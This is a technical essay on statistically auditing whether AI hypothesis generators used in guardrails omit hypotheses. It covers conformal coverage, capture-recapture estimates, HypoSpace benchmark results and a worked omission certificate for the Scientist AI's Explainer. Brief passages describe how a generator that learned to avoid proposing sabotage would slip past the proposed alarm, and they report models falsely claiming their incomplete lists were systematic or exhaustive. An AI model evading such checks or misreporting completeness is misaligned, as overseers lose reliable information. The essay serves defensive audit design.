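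Noorani and colleagues tested this on questions about geometric shapes, arithmetic and dates, using two older open models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. For comparison, they added the same label to Quach and colleagues' method, and they allowed their own method no more draws on average.

| Task | Target coverage | Coverage achieved | Sets with "everything else" | Same, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
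| Shapes | 60% | 61% | 7% | 40% |
| Shapes | 90% | 90% | 76% | 77% |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 95% | 16% | 70% |
| Arithmetic | 97% | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| Dates | 70% | 71% | 25% | 32% |
| Dates | 90% | 90% | 72% | 63% |

In the last row, the earlier method used the label less often but covered only 84% of the answers. The new method uses the label much less at moderate coverage targets. At the 90% target on shapes and dates, however, about three quarters of the sets include it. The coverage is real, but for most of those questions the user learns only that the answer could be anything.

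The method also needs a rule for which answers count as the same. Noorani and colleagues used a language model to group two answers if one implied the other and the second did not contradict the first. That probably does little harm with numbers and shapes, but it would work poorly for hypotheses. "The level sensor stuck" and "the alarm was broken" both imply "some equipment failed". If the vague proposal comes first, both specific ones join its group, and three different hypotheses count as one.

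### What the coverage guarantee averages over

The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose the model produces the right answer on 95% of the calibration questions but only 50% of the test questions. The cutoff from calibration leaves out "everything else", so coverage on the test questions is at most about 50%, although the target was 90%, and this shortfall can't be detected from the calibration data.

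Even with the right questions, the 90% is an average over all of them, so a method can reach it while failing completely on one kind of question. An omission certificate has the same limit. Quach and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own guarantee, and Xie and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input without stronger assumptions or infinite data.

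The guarantee in Noorani and colleagues also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions and no tied scores, the true coverage after calibration varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky auditor could end up with 85% coverage instead of 90%. Quach and colleagues control this risk separately by requiring, for example, that at least 95% of calibration sets lead to the promised coverage.

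The "everything else" label could work as an alarm for a theory generator. It would mark individual questions on which a hypothesis may be missing, which an omission certificate does not do, and a guardrail could withhold approval for those questions. To calibrate the alarm, the auditor could draw one reference hypothesis at random for each question and treat it as the right answer. The calibration set would then be an ordinary set of audit items and would depend on the reference class in the same way.

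The alarm is weakest when the generator consistently omits a hypothesis. If it repeats A and B and never proposes C, the estimated missing mass is zero, so "everything else" gets the highest possible score of 2 and enters the set last. If this happens on 5% of questions, the method can reach 90% coverage without marking any of them. A generator that had learned to avoid mentioning sabotage would produce this pattern.

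### Overlap between two generators

A second generator may find hypotheses the first can't. Comparing their outputs is similar to capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. They trap some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose generator A finds 60 hypotheses for a question, generator B finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. A has found 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If A also finds 60% of all hypotheses, its own 60 imply a total of 100:

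$$\hat N = \frac{60\times 50}{30} = 100.$$

The two lists contain 80 different hypotheses between them, so about 20 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. Chance variation alone gives a 95% range of roughly 84 to 116 for the total.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the assumptions behind the two-list estimate. The population must stay the same, every member must be equally likely to appear on a list, the lists must be independent, and the matching between lists must be free of errors. Matching errors can greatly change the estimate here. The estimated total rises to 150 if a strict judge recognizes only 20 of the 30 shared hypotheses, and falls to 75 if a lenient judge accepts 40 matches.

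The assumptions of equal chances and independence are even less plausible, because some hypotheses are obvious to both generators and others obscure to both. In the following example, the counts are the same but there are twice as many hypotheses.

| Kind of hypothesis | Total | A finds | B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 |
| Obscure | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

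The generators work independently within each kind, so the formula would give the correct totals of 50 and 150 if applied to each kind separately. For the combined counts, it gives 100 instead of 200, which implies 20 unseen hypotheses when there are 120. An auditor who could sort the hypotheses by difficulty would avoid this error, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will be hard for a generator to produce.

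Early attempts to measure the web ran into the same problem. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts how Lawrence and Giles estimated its size in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. They recognized that the engines tended to find the same pages, which made their figure a lower bound. When Dobra and Fienberg allowed for some pages being harder to find than others, they got an estimate about 2.5 times as high. Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so an estimate from two of them is likely to be too low. (Two generators with opposite specialties would overlap too little, and the estimate would be too high.)

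With three or more generators, an auditor can allow for some dependence between pairs. The usual models must still assume that no interaction involves all the lists at once, and the auditor can't test this assumption because the data don't include the hypotheses missing from every list.

If we add 100 hypotheses that neither generator can propose, A still finds 60, B still finds 50, and they still share 30. The estimate stays at 100 while the true total rises from 200 to 300. As with hypotheses outside a fixed reference class, running the same two generators for longer won't reveal the added ones.

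### Why the total has no upper limit

The problem remains even if every hypothesis has some chance of appearing. Link (2003) showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that reasonable models that assume very different population sizes can predict essentially the same observations. Even a very large sample may not show which model is right.

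A follow-up by Link (2004), *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives numerical examples. Applied to hypotheses, they correspond to an auditor running a generator five times and counting how many runs include each hypothesis. Some hypotheses are more likely to appear than others, so the auditor has to assume a distribution for these probabilities. The table compares two standard choices, the logit-normal and the beta.

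| Number of runs that include it | Share of seen hypotheses, logit-normal | Share of seen hypotheses, beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| **Unseen for every 100 seen** | **83** | **156** |

The predicted observations are almost identical, but one model implies nearly twice as many unseen hypotheses as the other. In another of Link's examples, with six runs, the predictions match exactly, but one model implies 22 unseen members and the other 15. Every member of the population in that example has at least a 5% chance of appearing at least once, so very rare members aren't the only cause of such disagreements.

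Statisticians have disputed how serious this is. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) summarizes part of the exchange. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini found conditions under which the data determine the population size within a given family of distributions, and Link replied that the ambiguity remains between families. *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2009) argues that Link's result comes from using a conditional likelihood, and that the complete likelihood, which also uses the number of distinct members in the sample, can overcome the ambiguity.

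That number probably doesn't help much in practice. Mao and Lindsay (2007) study repeated draws from one source in *Estimating the number of classes*, and find that it carries little information about the total number of classes. They prove that without that number, any valid 95% upper limit on the odds that a class goes unseen must be infinite at least 95% of the time. Upper limits on the total are also often infinite.

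A small missing mass can contain any number of very rare hypotheses. A missing mass of 3% could consist of 30 hypotheses that each appear once in 1,000 draws, or 30,000 that each appear once in a million. The next proposal has a 3% chance of being new in both cases, so the auditor can estimate the missing mass without being able to put an upper limit on the number of hypotheses in it.

Lower limits survive because many one-offs are evidence that more hypotheses remain. If $f_1$ hypotheses appear once and $f_2$ appear twice, a standard estimate due to Anne Chao puts the number unseen at a minimum of about

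$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

If 30 hypotheses appear once and 15 appear twice, at least about 30 remain unseen. Mao and Lindsay apply several lower bounds to a sample of 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 genes, of which 1,434 appeared once and 253 twice. Chao's formula gives a total of about 5,900 genes, and their preferred estimate is 7,392. A cautious 95% lower limit, which makes no assumption about how common each gene is, is about 4,400.

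An auditor can't certify that a list is complete from a lower limit on the number of unseen hypotheses. A lower limit of 20 is a good reason to reject a list of 80, but a lower limit of zero isn't enough to accept it, because some hypotheses could still be missing.

The auditor can make the problem easier by estimating the size of a smaller population. In *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) propose estimating only the number of members whose chance of capture exceeds a chosen threshold. In their simulations, this gave much smaller errors than estimating the whole population, even when the whole population was the target. An auditor could use such an estimate to check whether a reference class contains nearly everything that a set of generators proposes reasonably often. The estimate would leave out hypotheses that all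 of the generators rarely or never propose, which are the ones a guardrail built on such generators is most likely to miss.

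## Audits in which every required hypothesis can be listed

In some artificial problems, a computer program can list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. An auditor can then compare a generator's proposals with the list to see exactly which hypotheses are missing, without having to estimate how many remain unseen. Chen and colleagues built HypoSpace, the benchmark mentioned earlier, from three such problems. They posted it in October 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

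### How HypoSpace works

In the causal task, a hypothesis is a network of arrows without loops, and disturbing one node affects every node downstream of it. Suppose there are three nodes, A, B and C, and disturbing A changes both B and C. Five networks fit that result. A may point to B and C with no arrow between them, the arrows may run from A to B to C or from A to C to B, and each of these two chains may also have a direct arrow from A to its last node. If disturbing B then changes only C, the two networks that remain are the chain from A to B to C with and without the direct arrow from A to C.

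In the spatial task, the model receives a top view of a block structure and proposes three-dimensional structures that match it. No block may float, and no stack may be more than three blocks high. If the top view shows three occupied squares, each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, so 27 structures fit. The third task is the genetic one described earlier, in which the hypotheses are logical formulas for how a trait is inherited.

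For each problem, Chen and colleagues measure three things. Validity is the fraction of proposals that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the fraction that differ from all earlier proposals, whether or not they are valid. Recovery is the fraction of the full list that the model found. Suppose the full list is the five networks above and a model makes five proposals. Three are valid and new, one repeats an earlier valid network, and one is new but wrong. The model's validity and uniqueness are both 80%, and its recovery is 60%.

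One minus recovery is the omission rate for a hypothesis chosen at random from the list, where the draw budget is the number of proposals. Chen and colleagues usually set this budget equal to the length of the list, which is strict because every repeated or invalid proposal guarantees an omission.

### Recovery with 160 valid graphs

The clearest result comes from causal problems with 160 admissible graphs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 proposed only valid graphs, but they found only 71.2%, 72.4% and 57.7% of them, respectively. GPT-5 found about 114 graphs on average, and its other 46 proposals were repeats. Checking only whether each proposal was correct would have given all three models a perfect score.

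How bad these figures are depends on whether the model could see its earlier proposals. If it draws 160 graphs independently, it will often repeat itself even when every graph is equally likely. Each graph then has a chance of $(1-1/160)^{160}$, or 37%, of never appearing, so the expected recovery is about 63%, and any preference for some graphs over others lowers it. GPT-5 and Gemini exceeded this highest expected recovery for independent draws, and Grok 4 fell only slightly below it.

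Chen and colleagues' general protocol has the model draw independent samples from a fixed prompt, but their descriptions of the three tasks include earlier proposals in the model's input. The results fit only the task descriptions. On the spatial problems with 27 structures, Grok 4 recovered an average of 99.8% of them with 27 proposals. Independent draws could recover at most 64% on average, and the chance that all 27 would be different is about one in 41 billion.

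A good generator that can see the history can avoid repeats and recover everything, so recovery on the 160-graph problems should be compared with 100%. By that standard Grok 4 looks much worse, because it repeated itself more often than random picks from the valid graphs would. Chen and colleagues derive a bound on recovery for generators that favor a few answers, but the bound assumes independent draws, so it explains the general tendency and doesn't apply directly to these runs.

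An auditor has to know which procedure the deployed system uses. A system that requests hypotheses in separate calls, without showing the model its earlier answers, could recover considerably less than these figures suggest.

The seven models in the benchmark date from May 2024 to August 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the recovery rates are a poor guide to current generators. The rates still show what kinds of omission a complete list can expose.

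### A whole class of missing formulas

The genetic task was the hardest. The table divides each model's proposals in the task's most difficult setting into invalid proposals, repeats of valid formulas, and new valid formulas. The last group gives the recovery rate, which the final two columns split between simple formulas, with up to three logical operators, and complex ones, with four or five.

| Model | Invalid | Valid repeats | Recovery | Simple formulas recovered | Complex formulas recovered |
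|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.9% | 17.1% | 48.0% | 68% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 4.8% | 47.4% | 67% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 59.4% | 4.1% | 36.5% | 52% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.1% | 13.1% | 23.8% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 54.0% | 14.1% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4% | 55.6% | 11.0% | 17% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute low recovery mainly to models repeating a few hypotheses. This describes GPT-4o and Llama well, since more than half of their proposals were valid formulas they had already given. Grok 4 rarely repeated a valid formula, and most of its proposals were invalid. Only 1.4% of its proposals were both invalid and new, so it may have kept repeating the same wrong formulas, or the scoring program may not count an unreadable answer as new. More variety would help GPT-4o, but Grok 4 first needs to check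 its formulas against the data.

No model recovered any complex formulas. The same pattern appears in a separate comparison of prompting methods, whose percentages fit a list of 78 formulas, 49 simple and 29 complex. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 found 61.2% (30) of the simple formulas, but neither it nor the other six models found any complex ones.

A reference class pooled from the other six models' proposals would have contained no complex formulas, so an audit of GPT-5 against it could not have tested for any. The complete list exposes the gap because a program generated it by enumerating every formula, including those a language model might be unlikely to propose.

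A recovery of zero doesn't prove that a model can't produce complex formulas. If each of 78 independent draws had a 1% chance of yielding one, all 78 would fail 46% of the time. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the same gap in seven models. The preference for simplicity was milder on causal problems with six nodes, where Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the graphs with up to three arrows and 36% of the rest. GPT-5 recovered nearly all of both kinds, so a model can show the preference in one task and not in another.

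The missing formulas may matter less for prediction than one would expect from the zeros. Each parent either has the trait or lacks it, which gives four combinations and therefore only $2^4 = 16$ different rules for predicting whether the offspring has it. Many of the 78 formulas must therefore make the same predictions as one another. Formulas with at most three uses of "and", "or" and "not" can express 14 of the 16 rules. The other two, "exactly one parent has the trait" and "both or neither has it", take four uses. Allowing other kinds of operator could shorten these formulas but not lengthen them. A generator that found every simple formula and no complex one would therefore lack at most two rules.

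Whether that counts as a serious omission depends on the question. Predicting the offspring's trait requires only one formula for each rule. But finding out which biological mechanism produces the trait may require distinguishing formulas that make the same predictions, because their predictions could differ if one step in the mechanism were disabled. HypoSpace counts these formulas as different hypotheses, but an auditor for a guardrail might reasonably count them as one.

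### Models that stop too early

Chen and colleagues also asked three models to explain their reasoning while listing hypotheses for a genetic problem with one observation and 40 admissible formulas. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found 9. All three started with formulas that had few operators and largely neglected those with four or five, which made up most of the 40.

The models' explanations for stopping differed. GPT-4o's described its coverage of the possibilities as systematic, although its list was missing 31 of them. Gemini's and Grok's suggested that their lists were long enough, or that the possibilities were unlimited, when there were exactly 40. A theory generator's claim to have finished is therefore weak evidence that its list is complete. Chen and colleagues classified these explanations by searching for words such as "sufficient" and "exhaustive". This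 rough method may have misclassified some explanations, but it doesn't affect the counts of missing formulas.

### Stratified prompts and larger budgets

One remedy is to divide the hypotheses into groups, such as simple and complex formulas, and prompt the model for each group in turn. Chen and colleagues call this stratified decoding and report that it partly reduced the loss of coverage. It works against a generator's bias toward certain hypotheses, but whoever writes the prompts has to know which groups exist. Asking separately for simple and complex formulas would not lead a generator to propose temperature as a cause if neither prompt allowed for it.

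Prompting a model for more varied hypotheses can also reduce coverage. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) tested this on a search system that matches facts to standard concepts. For each fact, a language model wrote four hypotheses about the right concept, and the system retrieved 200 candidates for each hypothesis. With ordinary repeated sampling, the right concept was among the candidates for 73.5% of facts. This fell to 66.4% with prompts that demanded different hypotheses, and to 68.2% with prompts that assigned each hypothesis a different dimension.

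The four searches overlapped less under both kinds of prompt, but each hypothesis was less accurate, and this loss outweighed the gain in variety. HypoSpace gives equal credit for every admissible hypothesis, whereas this system had one right concept to find for each fact. A stratified prompt is therefore more promising when each group is likely to contain a serious hypothesis. An auditor should compare such a prompt with plain sampling before relying on it.

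Making more proposals is a simpler remedy, and Chen and colleagues also tried tripling the budget. They argue that better coverage requires changing which hypotheses the model tends to propose, not just drawing more often. The effect of a larger budget depends heavily on how evenly the draws are spread. With 160 hypotheses and independent draws, a generator that is equally likely to propose each one recovers 63% of them on average in 160 draws and 95% in 480. If 99% of the draws instead fall on half of the hypotheses, the same increase raises recovery only from 44% to 53%.

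### What a complete list settles

Checking one set of proposals against a complete list of the hypotheses required for one problem removes sampling error. HypoSpace also uses a program to match proposals to hypotheses, so no lenient judge can count a missing hypothesis as found. The result still covers only that run of the generator.

Extending the result to other problems reintroduces sampling error. On the hardest genetic problems, GPT-5's recovery averaged 48%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points. If that average came from 30 problems, the number in Chen and colleagues' example commands, its margin of error would be about five points. That margin would apply only to problems generated in the same way.

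A generator can also have a high average recovery rate and still omit structures on many problems. GPT-5 recovered 98.8% of the structures in the spatial problems with 27 possibilities, so it missed about one structure for every three problems. If it never missed more than one per problem, it left something out on 32% of them. By the earlier calculation, certifying that at most 1% of problems have any omission would require complete recovery on 299 independently drawn problems.

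The list is also complete only within the language the program uses to write hypotheses, which is why no formula in the genetic task involves temperature. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) points out that benchmarks whose hypotheses can all be listed do not directly evaluate a well-supported proposal outside the predefined set.

Open-ended benchmarks can give credit for such a proposal, but they can't count everything that is missing. *Before the Action*, the safety-investigation benchmark described earlier, withholds the reference hypotheses from the models and enters them in the comparison as an anonymous competitor. It explains that a well-grounded hypothesis may be valid even if it is absent from the reference. Judges rank whole sets of hypotheses on qualities such as breadth and evidence, so a model can beat the human reference set while omitting a hypothesis that the set contains.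 The model's rank gives no upper bound on its omission rate.

Chen and colleagues also tested models on real genetic data from yeast, but it is unclear how many hypotheses each model had to find. They write in the introduction that more than 100 hypotheses fit the observations, but their results are in sevenths, as if there were only seven to find. If there are seven, finding one more raises recovery by 14 percentage points. If there are over 100 and the model made only seven proposals, recovery can't exceed 7%. The case illustrates reasonably well that real data can leave many hypotheses open, but its percentages don't reliably measure omission.

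### A required statement in the Scientist AI

A rule can also make a complete list possible by specifying what the generator must propose. For example, Requirement 4.6 of LawZero's 2026 safety paper specifies what the generator must propose about the truth of any claim asserted in a query.

The rule follows from how the Scientist AI would store its data. Bengio and colleagues want to record most ordinary sources as communication acts, which state who said what without implying that it was true. Their example is a Flat Earth Society page that says the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record states only that the page made this claim in 2025. Under Requirement 4.6, the Explainer must also propose the claim itself as a statement, and the Predictor must estimate its probability, which should be close to zero.

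Without such statements, the Predictor might learn to predict what people write without learning to judge whether it is true. Including them trains it to estimate the truth of claims, even in fields where the data contain hardly any direct observations. It also lets the Predictor explain many records with one fact. For example, the fact that an alarm was off may explain why several people reported that it was.

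The auditor can list the required statements by reading the query. If an investigator's report says technicians left the high-level alarm switched off, the required statement is "Technicians left the high-level alarm switched off." "The investigator believed the alarm was off" doesn't match, because it is about the investigator's belief and could be true even if the alarm was on. "Somebody made a maintenance error" is too vague. A judge who accepted either of these would miss the failure the rule is meant to prevent.

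The auditor has to decide some cases in advance. "Red is the best color" may express a preference, in which case there is no claim about the world to include. A report that a technician said she had re-armed the alarm is a claim about what she said, and the auditor has to decide whether the Explainer must also include the statement that she re-armed it. Requiring it seems better for safety, because a guardrail would need information about whether the alarm was on.

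The draw budget should be one set of statements per query, because a set without the required statement breaks the rule even if another set contains it. Suppose an Explainer includes the statement in half of its sets. If the auditor pools 20 sets per query, the chance that all 20 lack the statement is about one in a million, so the Explainer would pass an audit of 3,000 queries 99.7% of the time.

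### A worked certificate

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor draws 3,000 queries independently from an archive, picks one asserted claim at random from each, and finds that the Explainer included the required statement every time. The exact 95% bound on recorded misses is

$$1-0.05^{1/3000} = 0.10\%.$$

The judge correctly records 90% of true misses and wrongly accepts the other 10%. By the earlier correction for matching errors, the bound becomes $0.0998\%/0.9 = 0.11\%$. The auditor also has good reason to believe that no pair of query and claim will be more than five times as likely in use as in the archive. Carrying the bound over to real use multiplies it by five, which gives 0.55%. The certificate could read as follows:

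> With 95% confidence, this Explainer omits the truth of an asserted claim on at most 0.55% of query–claim pairs in the stated use, under these conditions:
>
> - The Explainer's weights, instructions and sampling settings are the same in the audit and in use, and it carries no memory from one query to the next.
> - The reference class contains the truth of every claim that a query marks as asserted, including claims inside reported speech.
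> - The auditor drew 3,000 queries independently from the named archive and one claim at random from each.
> - The auditor looked for the required statement in a single set of statements from the Explainer.
> - A match had to state the claim or its direct negation as a fact about the world. Statements about what the speaker said or believed did not count.
> - The judge records at least 90% of true misses as misses.
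> - The judge recorded no misses in the audit. The auditor fixed the sample size and passing rule beforehand and made only this attempt.
> - No query–claim pair is more than five times as likely in use as in the archive.
> - For a given query–claim pair, the Explainer is no more likely to omit the required statement in use than in the audit.

The 90% figure would have to come from a test of the judge. If the judge correctly rejected all 36 independently chosen true misses, the auditor could be 97.5% confident that the judge catches at least 90% of them. Splitting the allowed error between this test and the main audit, as before, would raise the final bound from 0.55% to 0.68%. The factor of five is still an assumption about future use, and the 95% confidence level doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

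Because 0.55% is a bound on an average, the generator could still omit every claim on one topic, such as disabled alarms, if those claims make up half a percent of the claims in use.

### Enforcing the rule in code

Ordinary code can enforce Requirement 4.6, so a sampling audit is a poor way to do it. If each communication record marks the asserted claim, a program can copy the claim into the Explainer's list before the list reaches the Predictor. A second program can check every query, rather than a sample, and reject any list that omits the claim. Bengio and colleagues write that the design forces the truth of an observed claim to be one of the latent statements.

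The remaining risk is that the system marks claims incorrectly. If it records a sarcastic remark as a sincere assertion, the code will add the wrong statement. If it doesn't recognize an indirect accusation as a claim, the code will add nothing, and the check will still pass. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for this conversion of raw text into records but do not provide a finished algorithm. An auditor could have people identify the claims in a random sample of the original documents, then look for the corresponding statements in the Explainer's lists. That would test the conversion and the code together, which an audit starting from already marked claims can't do.

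Neither the code nor the certificate covers the Explainer's other explanations. Suppose a company says it tested the alarm on Tuesday. The rule requires the Explainer to include that statement, but not to propose that a manager invented the test to hide a fault or that an AI system altered the maintenance record. The Explainer could include the required statement on all 3,000 queries and never propose a deceptive motive.

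Bengio and colleagues expect explanations involving hidden agents to appear in the Explainer's output. Requirement 4.6 can't establish this, because it requires such an explanation only if someone has already asserted it. To test the expectation, an auditor would need cases of known deception that nobody in the record mentions, and a certificate from those cases would again cover only the kinds of deception the auditor had thought to include.
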